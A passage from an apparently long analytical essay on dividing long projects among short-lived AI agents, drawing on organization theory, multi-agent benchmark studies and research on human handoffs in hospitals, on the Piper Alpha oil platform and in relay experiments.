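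A different claim is that workers can't write down enough of what they know. Naur's compiler example suggests a test. Researchers could give fresh agents the code and documents of an unfamiliar program, ask for a long series of substantial changes, and have the original programmers judge whether each change fits the design. If the agents' changes fit as well as the original team's, Naur is wrong about agents. Passing the program's tests would not be enough because, as Naur pointed out, changes that look the same from outside can differ greatly in quality.

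Something close to this test is under way with curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In 2026 agents converted its 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, responded that his team had fixed a little over 200 bugs during the roughly three weeks the conversion took, and that none of the Rust versions had those fixes (quoted in Willison, 2026). He expected the team to fix another 200 within the next month and asked, "Will these clones keep up?" Agents have shown that they can reproduce the program from its text. If they can also maintain it for years without their patches obscuring its structure, that would be strong evidence against Naur's view.

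The remaining claim is that finding a good division of a project is itself the hard part, even if the project can be divided and documented. Newman lists breaking a large change into manageable steps among the skills he needed at Scalyr, and Cotra has a similar worry about the planning step. One could test this by giving two teams of agents the same large project, but only one of them an expert's division of it. If the team without it does about as well at about the same cost, finding the division isn't the bottleneck. If the expert's division makes a large difference, some of the successes so far look less general, because the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had a known proof to follow and the agents that rewrote curl had the original program to work from.

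## How far long work can be divided

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem and building Scalyr were both long projects, but they divide very differently. Once a lemma has a precise statement, one agent can prove it without knowing how another agent proves the next one. Scalyr's engineers could not have listed most of their later tasks in 2011. This suggests a middle view, that short-lived agents suit some long projects but not others. The deciding factor is interdependence, the degree to which the right way to do one part depends on how the other parts are done.

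### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

The sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967). Each needs its own kind of coordination.

Two branches of a company in different cities have pooled interdependence. They may never exchange work, but both depend on the same company, so each suffers if the other does badly enough to endanger it. Head office can coordinate them with standard rules, such as a common accounting method.

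When a factory makes parts for an assembly plant, the interdependence is sequential. The plant can't assemble anything until the parts arrive, so the two need a plan for what the factory will deliver and when.

Interdependence is reciprocal when work goes back and forth. An airline's maintenance crews supply planes that are fit to fly, and its flight operations send back planes that need repair. Nobody can schedule every repair in advance, so the two departments have to keep each other informed and change their plans as they go. Thompson called this mutual adjustment. It takes more communication and decision-making than any other kind of coordination, and rules take the least. He therefore expected organizations to put people whose work is reciprocal into the same small group, and to rely on plans and rules between groups.

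Pooled work suits short-lived agents almost perfectly. Extra agents can't speed up a purely sequential project, but agents working in turn could still finish it. How long the project must be before splitting it is worthwhile depends on how much is lost at each handoff. The main obstacle is reciprocal work, in which decisions all affect one another. If a cluster of these decisions fits into one context window, a single agent can make them together. Otherwise, several agents have to keep telling each other what they have changed.

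Cotra's browser game is a small cluster of this kind, since one worker can build all of it in a day. Her argument requires the clusters to stay small even when the project is large, which is roughly what Simon meant by near decomposability. Thompson's categories don't measure how large the clusters are in a typical project. They describe both the work and how an organization has arranged it, so a better arrangement may turn reciprocal work into a kind that needs less coordination.

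### What coordination costs

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he pointed out that if every worker on a project has to coordinate with every other, the number of links between *n* workers is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that ten people have 45 pairwise links and fifty people have 1,225, about 27 times as many. Newcomers also need training. Brooks imagined three people with four months for a job of twelve person-months, who take two months to finish the first month's work. Nine person-months of work remain and two months are left, so their manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, only two people make progress that month. Seven person-months then remain for five people with one month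 to go, and somebody has to divide the work again, this time into five parts.

The formula gives an upper limit on communication links, because most pairs of workers on a large project don't need to talk. Fifty workers who deal only with a manager have fifty links. Brooks favored a "surgical team", in which one person does the central design and programming while specialists support them. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, built an agent version with a coordinator and restricted communication. It produced work of competitive quality and used about as many tokens as other multi-agent frameworks, but took longer.

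They also gave eight web applications to teams of 1 to 32 agents. Agents used the fewest tokens on average in teams of about eight, but this doesn't show that this size is best. The total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, and an agent that contributes very little also uses few tokens.

A manager reduces the links from 1,225 to fifty, but only by passing on part of what each worker knows. This works well if the rest doesn't matter to anyone else, as in Simon's insulated rooms, where only each room's average temperature affects the others. If the work is reciprocal, another worker may need the details the manager leaves out.

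Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits the division of labor, since a village can't keep a narrow specialist busy. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, doubted that market size is usually the limit in a modern economy. A large city has many pediatricians with similar skills, and they could specialize further if the number of patients were the only limit.

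In Becker and Murphy's model, a team has to complete a set of tasks that are all needed for the product. The more members it has, the fewer tasks each one covers and the better each becomes at them. Output per member is

*y*(*n*) = *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*)

where *B* is what a member of a team of *n* would produce if coordination cost nothing, and *C* is the cost of coordination per member. Both grow with the team. The best size is the point at which one more member would raise *C* by as much as *B*, and beyond it further specialization doesn't pay even if demand is unlimited. Cheaper coordination moves this point outward. So does more general knowledge, because it makes specialists more productive.

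Xian and colleagues similarly compare agent systems to firms, which gain from growth at first and later lose from it. But the gains and losses may be quite different for agents. Copies of one model start with the same skills and don't become experts by repeating a narrow task, so they lose one of the main benefits that Becker and Murphy described. They benefit instead from working at the same time and keeping their context windows small. Coordination may also take less effort, since a new copy can read the project's notes in minutes and doesn't occupy an experienced colleague for a month.

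### Designing a project so that it divides

Software engineers try to reduce interdependence before dividing the work. The standard method comes from David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example is a program that takes lines of text, such as book titles, and produces an alphabetical index in which each line appears once under every word it contains.

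The obvious design has a module for each step: reading the lines, shifting their words around, alphabetizing the results and printing them. All of these modules work directly on the stored text, so each depends on how the program stores it. If the text outgrows main memory and the programmers have to store it elsewhere, they must change every module.

Parnas's alternative adds a module for storage. The other modules request a word or a character from it through a fixed interface, and their programmers never learn how it works inside, so the same change now affects one module. Parnas advised designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then give each module one such decision to hide from the rest. This approach, called information hiding, replaces a long conversation between programmers with an agreement about the interface. In Thompson's terms, it replaces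 mutual adjustment with rules.

The method works only as well as the designer predicts what will change. Interfaces also don't hide everything. If one module becomes slow, the modules that rely on it become slow too. Much of the work Newman describes at Scalyr, such as tracing slowdowns, dealt with problems that interfaces don't hide.

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organizations produce designs that copy their communication structure, an idea now known as Conway's law. For example, two departments that seldom talk will tend to build two components that exchange little.

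Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak (2012) tested it in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*. They compared pairs of programs that do the same job, such as two spreadsheets. In each pair, a company whose employees shared goals and could easily talk to each other had developed one program, and a much more loosely connected open-source community had developed the other. For each program, the researchers mapped which source files depended on which and calculated how much of the program a change to one file could affect on average.

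In every pair, a change could spread less far in the open-source program, as Conway's law predicts, and in some pairs the difference was several-fold. But nobody assigned the programs to companies or communities at random. An open-source project needs code that strangers can work on, so a modular design may have attracted the community rather than resulted from it. Either way, splitting a project among agents probably also means deciding part of the product's design, perhaps before anyone understands the product well enough to design it.

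### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the broadest experiment on agents, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total budget, so a team couldn't do better just by reasoning more.

The study tested four team structures. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their results. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralized team, all the members debated with each other. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct exchange between workers.

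| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Best team, relative to the single agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralized) | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

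On average the teams did almost exactly as well as single agents, but the differences between tasks were very large. A financial question divides into pooled work. One agent could study the news about a merger, another the companies' official filings and a third the likely effects on operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were sequential. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did necessary work.

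The 70% loss comes from independent teams, which are poorly suited to tasks where each step depends on the last. But even the best structure lost 39%, so the choice of structure doesn't explain the whole loss. Communication used up budget that the agents needed for the task. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which going from two agents to four nearly triples the number of turns.

They also built a statistical model to predict how well an arrangement will do. It explains about 37% of the variation in results they did not use to fit it. A version that includes only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full model is better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of the held-out cases. But it does not predict success rates well on a benchmark that the researchers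 left out entirely.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 94% of the cases on the two sets of software and command-line tasks. But all the results come from only six benchmarks, and the effect behind the rule is no longer clearly significant when the analysis accounts for this. The office tasks also break the rule, because decentralized teams improved slightly on a single agent's success rate of 63%.

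A bigger limitation is that the tasks were short. An average attempt used 4,800 tokens of reasoning, or around 3,600 words, far from filling a context window. The experiment therefore couldn't test what Lin suspects is the main advantage of teams. Cotra would also expect short tasks to divide badly. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment is good evidence against splitting work that one agent can comfortably do, but it provides little evidence about projects that one agent can't do.

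### How much faster a team can be

Computer scientists have studied the same question for machines that share a computation. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up from *n* processors when a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel:

*S*(*n*) = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel, ten agents are at most 1 / (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred are about nine times as fast. No number of agents can be more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth of the work still takes as long as it would with one agent.

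Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether this limit applies to teams of agents. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In a mixed version, 10 formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on each other. Under Amdahl's law, five agents could finish these versions at most about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one agent.

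When the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand, the speed-ups came in the expected order. Even on the most parallel version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below it. The median speed-up over all versions was 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks, it was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent working alone. These agents overwrote each other's files and started on functions that depended on others not yet written. They had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. But they lost less time waiting for a slow teammate, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work.

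On the most serial tasks, teams with assigned work finished only 13% faster than a single agent but used almost six times as many tokens.

Amdahl's law leaves out coordination, but we can add it. Suppose again that 90% of the work is parallel, and that each pair of agents has to spend 1% of the time that the whole job would take one agent. Each member of a team of *n* then spends *n* − 1 such periods coordinating, and the job takes

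0.1 + 0.9/*n* + 0.01(*n* − 1)

of the time one agent would need. Ten agents are now 3.6 times as fast as one instead of 5.3, which is about the best this team can do. Fifty agents are only 1.6 times as fast, and a hundred are slower than one. The 1% is invented, but any fixed cost for each pair eventually has this effect. A large team has to be organized so that most pairs have nothing to discuss.

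A limit on speed doesn't necessarily prevent short-lived agents from finishing a long project. Suppose a project takes 100 person-years and a tenth of the work is serial. At human speed, no team could finish it in less than ten years. Agents usually work faster than people, so they might finish in an acceptable time. But if each agent does two weeks' worth of human work, the serial part would take about 250 agents in a row, and its success would depend on what survives all the handoffs between them.

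### Hierarchies of agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues found that assigning the work in advance helps. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller hierarchy, modeled on a company. Three agents acting as chief executive, technology officer and operating officer decided how to approach a question. A drafter then answered it, with a reviewer and a specialist if the managers chose to include them, and a last layer prepared and checked the final answer. In the flat version, the same roles discussed the question as equals.

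The researchers compared the two on three question-answering tests with each of three models, for nine comparisons in total. The hierarchy scored higher in seven and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. The flat team scored higher in the other two, both on MuSR, a test that requires drawing conclusions from long stories.

Some of the saving may have little to do with hierarchy, because the managers could let a drafter answer alone, whereas the flat team always held its discussion. The single agents also did suspiciously badly. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 31 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test on which specialized systems were scoring above 90 by 2020. It tried to answer even the questions that had no answer, so a better prompt might have closed part of the gap. The single agent used only 458 tokens per question on this test, against 3,245 for the hierarchy and 15,683 for the flat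 team. The experiment supports giving a team some structure, but it's weak evidence that such questions need a team.

### When developers should remove agents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised companies to consider using fewer subagents, the agents to which a lead agent delegates work. At several companies Anthropic compared, one agent with written instructions for different kinds of work frequently gave better results than a set of specialist subagents, often faster and at lower cost. One company used about a dozen specialists for a single customer service, which made answers slower and their style inconsistent. Anthropic often sees companies give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organization chart. Anthropic describes this as an example of Conway's law.

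Anthropic still recommends subagents when a full context window measurably harms a single agent's work, or when several tasks can run in parallel and each needs a fresh context only until it is done. They can also help if one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

Graham Neubig of OpenHands, an open-source project for software agents, had given similar advice in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, when GPT-4o was a leading model. He considers a team in which one agent locates a fault, another edits the code and a third verifies the repair. The verifier can't look for the fault itself because only the first agent has the tools for that, and the other two receive only a summary of what the first agent learned. Neubig would rather give one agent all the tools. He makes an exception for agents that hold confidential information or represent different people.

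*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, supports this advice for medium-sized programming jobs. It compared single agents with teams on 50 web applications, using two recent models at two levels of reasoning effort. In each team, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, depending on the model and the effort, and three of the four differences in score could be due to chance. The exception was OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol at medium effort, where using a team raised the score from 77.6% to 84.9%. Setting the single agent to maximum effort raised it to 89%, but that cost more than the team and took three times as long.

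With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the lead agent usually wrote down how the parts of the application should fit together before delegating any of them, much as Parnas would have advised. But at maximum effort, its teams cost $122 per application, compared with $24 for a single agent, and took more than twice as long. They scored 3.4 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. A single Opus agent already passed about nine tests in ten, so a team had little left to improve.

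Better models may need less organization imposed on them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) observes that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which go out of date as models improve. Luo's *Freehand* (2026) tested a scaffold that gives the model little more than a shell and its own memory and lets it decide how to work. With leading models from three companies, this scaffold beat each company's own in all 11 comparisons, by 5.1 points on average and at about half the cost. With weaker models, the companies' scaffolds did better. The scaffolds differ in many ways besides the use of subagents, so this is only indirect evidence about teams.

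Delegating easy work can still save money. *Delegent* (Jimmy Lin, 2026) left a leading model in charge of long programming tasks but had it pass chores, such as running tests and searching code, to a small model on the user's own computer. This cut spending on the leading model by 67% without lowering the quality of the work.

The clearest gains from teams come from tasks that a single agent can't finish well. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026) describes a system in which a manager agent works out which parts of a job depend on which, then assigns the parts that are ready to engineer agents. Each engineer works in its own copy of the code and tests its changes before the manager merges them. The system scored 14.3 percentage points higher than a single agent at rebuilding Python libraries from scratch, and 26.7 points higher at reproducing the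 results of research papers. Giving the single agent more steps didn't close the gap, because after a while it repeated itself or broke code that had worked.

When Geng let the engineers edit the same copy of the code, performance dropped considerably. One agent might rename a function while another was writing code that used the old name. Adding engineers also helped less and less once they outnumbered the parts that could be worked on in parallel, as Amdahl's law predicts. However, the library tasks come with the original library's interface and tests, so human programmers had already made many of the decisions about dividing the work.

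## What is lost when one person takes over from another

If the serial part of a project takes 250 agents in a row, it contains 249 handoffs, and even a small loss at each one could ruin the project. Few human projects change hands that often, but a hospital patient may pass from one doctor to another a dozen times in a week. Researchers have carefully counted the mistakes in hospitals because they do so much harm.

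### Handoffs in hospitals

North American hospitals have cut the working hours of residents, who are doctors in training. Shorter shifts leave residents less tired but require more handoffs. Developers face a similar choice between keeping an agent whose context window is nearly full and starting a fresh one that has to rely on notes. In both cases, better handoffs increase the benefit of replacing the worker.

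Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a way to improve handoffs on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They called it I-PASS, after five things that every handoff should include:

- **I**llness severity, or how sick the patient is.
- **P**atient summary: why the patient came in, what has happened since and what the current plan is.
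- **A**ction list: what the next doctor has to do.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

Residents had to hand over every patient both in writing and in person. They also attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-playing, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback.

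Each hospital collected data for six months, introduced the program over the next six, then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as before. Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
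| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Injuries caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from treatment that involved no error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23%, and the injuries they caused fell by 30%. Once the residents had learned the method, the average spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4. Medication errors, which a doctor can make even after an excellent handoff, were about half of the total and didn't change significantly.

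The rate of injuries that involve no error (third row) hardly changed. Better handoffs can't prevent these injuries, but their rate would probably have fallen too if the hospitals had simply admitted healthier patients in the second period.

However, no hospital kept its old handoffs during the same period, so other improvements at these hospitals could account for part of the drop. The nurses who looked for errors also knew which period it was. Two hospitals began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, at least twice the rate of any other, and they account for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, so some of this may be chance. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six.

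The study also provides only a lower limit on how much is lost in a handoff, because it compares ordinary handoffs with better ones rather than with no handoffs at all. If I-PASS caused the whole drop in errors, ordinary handoffs were responsible for at least 5.7 errors per 100 admissions, or 23% of the errors before the program.

Later studies mostly confirm that I-PASS improves the handoffs themselves. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine handoff elements were still better after 18 months. But it found no significant change in readmissions or tracked complications, such as urinary tract infections. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital with far fewer resources, reports improvement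 in every element.

According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, the protocol's most obvious weakness is that it's hard to keep people following it. The paper describes a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. A scaffold could require agents to complete such a form at every handoff, which hospitals can't do with tired residents.

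### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Most of the physical evidence sank, so the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, Lord Cullen, relied heavily on witnesses and could establish only the most likely cause. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of his findings by an American chemical safety center, traces the first explosion to a job that one shift had left unfinished.

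The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that it separated from natural gas. Pump A was out of service for repair. Under a separate permit, workers had also removed its relief valve for testing and loosely fitted a metal blank over the open pipe. They couldn't finish by the end of the shift, so their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how far the work had got.

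At the shift change, the outgoing crew mentioned the pump but not the valve, and neither log mentioned the valve. The two permits did not refer to each other. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, the safety office filed suspended permits by trade, not by location, so someone looking for work on pump A could easily have missed one. It was also hard to see from the pump that the valve was gone, because it belonged one floor up and about 15 meters away.

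At about 9:45 p.m., pump B stopped and the operators couldn't restart it. They knew pump A was awaiting repair, but also that the repair hadn't begun and the fault wasn't especially serious. Given what they knew, their decision to start pump A was reasonable. Perhaps as little as 30 kilograms of condensate leaked from the blank and exploded at about 10 p.m.

It would have taken one sentence to tell the next shift that the valve was off. Somebody knew this, and it was on paper, but not where the next shift would look. A list of unfinished jobs for each pump would probably have been enough.

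Piper Alpha had a rule that could have caught the problem. Occidental, which ran the platform, required maintenance workers and operators to inspect the site and sign off permits together. But both groups were busy with their own shift changes, so maintenance workers got used to signing the permits alone and leaving them on a desk. Ten months before the disaster, a worker had died in an accident that exposed weaknesses in the permits and the handovers. CCPS reports that managers still assumed the permit system worked because nobody had told them otherwise.

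Factors other than the handover explain why so many people died. The crew had set the fire pumps to manual to protect divers, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps. Pipelines from other platforms kept feeding the fire. Still, a single omission in the handover was enough to start the disaster, and a 23% drop in average errors gives little sense of how much harm one bad handoff can do.

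### Knowing who knows what

Someone who takes over a patient or a pump has to learn the state of the work. In a team, a newcomer also has to learn whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for a system in which group members remember different things and know who remembers what. Such a group can draw on more knowledge than any one member could hold. Wegner first studied this in couples.

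In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and then build a radio. People trained in a group stayed with it, while those trained alone had new partners. The groups that had trained together remembered more and built better radios. From videotapes, Liang and colleagues concluded that the main reason was transactive memory, the members' shared knowledge of who knows what. Signs of it include members specializing in different steps, working together smoothly and trusting each other's knowledge.

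Training together might also help for other reasons, such as getting people used to working in a group. In 2000, Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky trained people alone, then gave them written information about each other's skills. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. This suggests that people can put a transactive memory on paper, at least for a task as small as assembling a radio. A project directory that lists who worked on each part would be a simple version.

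Lewis and Herndon (2011) review later laboratory and workplace studies, in which groups with better transactive memory consistently performed better. The workplace studies are harder to interpret because a team that does well may stay together longer, and its members may get to know each other better as a result.

### A laser that nobody could build from papers

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a harder kind of transfer in *The TEA Set* (1974). A Canadian defense laboratory had announced a new carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories wanted to build their own. Articles describing the laser were available, but Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Talking to a go-between who knew about the laser but hadn't built one wasn't enough.

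Collins later used the laser's wiring to explain why. The wires between a capacitor and the electrodes had to be short. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected but usually not how long the wires are, so a scientist could follow the diagram correctly and still build a laser that didn't work. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser might get the length right without knowing it mattered.

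This resembles Naur's argument that documents cannot replace contact with a program's original team. But scientists write journal articles to report results and get credit, so an article is a poor substitute for notes written to help a successor. The laboratories were also competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A colleague who wanted the next person to succeed would have written down much more, but might still have left out the length of a wire because it seemed unimportant.

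In 2001 Collins described an even longer delay. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. A group in Glasgow finally succeeded after the Russian and Glasgow teams had spent time in each other's laboratories.

### Notes compared with conversation

Hospitals and laboratories differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much people can convey through notes alone. *Passing the Baton*, by Parke, Hobbs and Kanki, compared several kinds of handoff in an experiment at NASA. Fifty people worked ten-minute shifts in groups of five, replacing corroded nuts and washers on eight large bolts. Each part needed approval between shifts, so nobody could finish a replacement without handing it over. At the end of a shift, people had five minutes to prepare or give a handoff.

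When the outgoing worker left only written notes, an average of 6.2 of the eight bolts had errors. The average fell to 3.5 when the two workers could also talk face to face, to 3.6 when a video recording was added to the notes, and to 4.0 when an audio recording was added. Surprisingly, it was also lower, at 4.8, when the outgoing worker left no message and could only arrange the parts on the table, though the difference from written notes alone could be due to chance.

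The people who could only write wrote about 50% more than the others, counting words and diagrams. The extra writing didn't prevent errors, and someone with a ten-minute shift has little time to read. Parke and colleagues also found that people considered giving a handoff easier than receiving one. A writer may think the notes are clear and never learn that they weren't.

Asking questions seems to have added little, since video did almost as well as conversation. But the video could show where each part belonged, which matters much more for a bolt than for a legal argument. The error count is also imperfect because it includes only bolts that somebody had worked on. A group that got less done had fewer chances to make an error, and the paper doesn't report how much each group completed. The safest conclusion is that more writing doesn't necessarily make a better handoff.

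### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research organization, ran the closest human test of the case for short-lived agents. It was studying whether problem factorization, or splitting a problem into pieces, works when solving each piece requires no knowledge of the whole. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. Each volunteer worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had never seen the problem. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

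The players solved only four of the 40 problems. They worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. That is within the range of what one person would have needed, so many relays may have failed because they stopped too early. Only 25 of the relays had more than five players. The players also had little practice at this, and Ought had no comparison group of people who worked alone. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

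One relay player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and on a few problems spent the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a small, separate job. For example, one problem about prime numbers required a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which anyone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players gradually developed their own protocol, labeling notes so that others knew what to skip, and some spent entire turns tidying the document.

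The longest relay had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on one problem. Through their notes and code, they passed on substantial progress, but also a mistake in one line that wrongly handled the first digit of a number. Nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find the mistake, and it was still there when the last player finished.

We can describe the reading problem with a simple model. Suppose each player has a turn of length *T*, and catching up takes a fraction *c* of the time it would take one person to do all the work so far. If the relay has made progress worth *W*, the next player adds

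*T* − *cW*

and progress stops when this reaches zero, at *W* = *T*/*c*. With ten-minute turns and *c* = 10%, no relay can get past 100 minutes' worth of progress, no matter how many people join. Getting to 90 minutes takes 22 players, or three hours and forty minutes of labor. With turns of 80 hours, the limit rises to 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The 10% is invented, but any fixed percentage produces a limit. Longer turns raise the limit without removing it. A relay can finish a project of any length only if catching up always takes less than one turn, even as the project grows. That is possible if each worker needs to know only one part of the project, like the player who wrote the prime check, or if good summaries replace old notes instead of adding to them. So the time needed to catch up depends on how well the project divides as well as on how well people write.

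The researcher who invented the game expected it to work much better with longer turns. He thought it would be impossible with ten-second turns and quite a bit easier with two-week turns. Nobody seems to have tested two-week turns on people.

### Temporary workers and fixed plans

Companies can hire freelancers online for longer than ten minutes, and researchers have tried different ways of organizing them. In the traditional method, called a workflow, someone divides a job into small tasks beforehand, and each worker completes one task and passes on the result. In programming, such a task may take less than 15 minutes and require little knowledge of the project.

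In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine studied six teams, with 22 freelancers in total, that each followed a workflow toward a complex web development goal. They examined chat logs, survey answers, activity records and the finished work. The workflows helped workers see how their tasks fitted together, but often stopped them from changing the plan when they discovered it needed to change.

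Six case studies can't prove a claim as broad as the one in the title. The study had no comparison teams that were free to change their plans, so it can't show how much that freedom would have helped. The general claim also relies on older research on organizations, according to which people must adapt as they go to reach any sufficiently complex goal. This is close to Newman's view that doing the work changes what its parts should be.

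The same researchers and several colleagues tried a more flexible arrangement in *Flash Organizations* (2017). Their software gave freelancers roles in teams, with a leader at the top. Strangers in such roles know what they are responsible for and whom they report to, as on a film set, so a replacement can step in. Workers could also propose changes to the tasks, roles or teams, which the leader reviewed much as programmers review changes to shared code.

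The researchers set up three of these organizations and hired dozens of freelancers. One organization produced an app that lets ambulance crews report on a patient before reaching the hospital, another a storytelling card game, and the third a web portal for planning workshops. Each took about six weeks. All three goals were too open-ended for anyone to specify every step at the start.

These results are encouraging for teams of temporary workers, but there was again no comparison group, and several things could explain the success. The freelancers were specialists, they could talk to each other, and many had far more time than Ought's players. Each organization also had a leader who knew the project's history, so freelancers could come and go without the team losing track of what it was trying to build.

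### What a protocol can carry over

In his work on sapphire, Collins gave several reasons why one laboratory may not learn what another knows, and they help explain the other cases too. One is that people sometimes hide what they know. A protocol can require them to share it, and agents working for the same company have little reason to hide anything.

Another reason is that the two workers pay attention to different things. The outgoing worker cannot list every detail and has to guess which ones the next person will need. The supervisor on Piper Alpha may not have expected anyone to start pump A that night. Two parts of I-PASS address this problem. The contingency plan makes the outgoing doctor think about what the next shift might face. The incoming doctor also repeats the main points back, which reveals misunderstandings while the doctor who knows the patient is still there. This requires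 the two to overlap, which an agent's scaffold can arrange only if it starts the new agent before the old one runs out of context.

Some knowledge is easier to show than to describe. NASA's volunteers did better with video than with notes alone, and visitors to a laboratory could look at a working laser. For software, the equivalent is probably a working example or a test that anyone can run.

Knowledge that people don't realize they have is the hardest to hand over. Nobody will write down the length of a wire if nobody knows that it matters. The receiver may still pick it up by copying a working device or watching someone at work. This suggests keeping the original material as well as the summary, since a writer who doesn't know what is important will leave some of it out. Collins also allowed for skills that people may never be able to put into words, such as speaking a native language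 correctly. It is unclear how much of a long project depends on such skills. A newcomer who already has the skill doesn't need to learn it from a predecessor, and copies of the same model all start with the same skills.

A handover protocol works best for passing on the current state of the work, the next steps, the known risks and the names of people to ask. It is much less useful for passing on a doubt that nobody has recognized as important, and it can't correct a mistake that the outgoing worker believes to be true. Most of the successful cases also had someone who stayed with the work. A resident who hands over a patient in the evening often returns the next morning, and the flash organizations kept their leaders. Ought's relays had no such person, and the four problems they solved were small enough for one person to finish in an afternoon.

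## What is lost when one AI agent takes over from another

An agent becomes less reliable as its context window fills up, but a team also loses reliability when it replaces that agent with a fresh one that has only a summary of the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) calls the first loss the attention tax and the second the handoff tax. Replacing an agent makes sense only if the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax it adds.

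### How a long context causes errors

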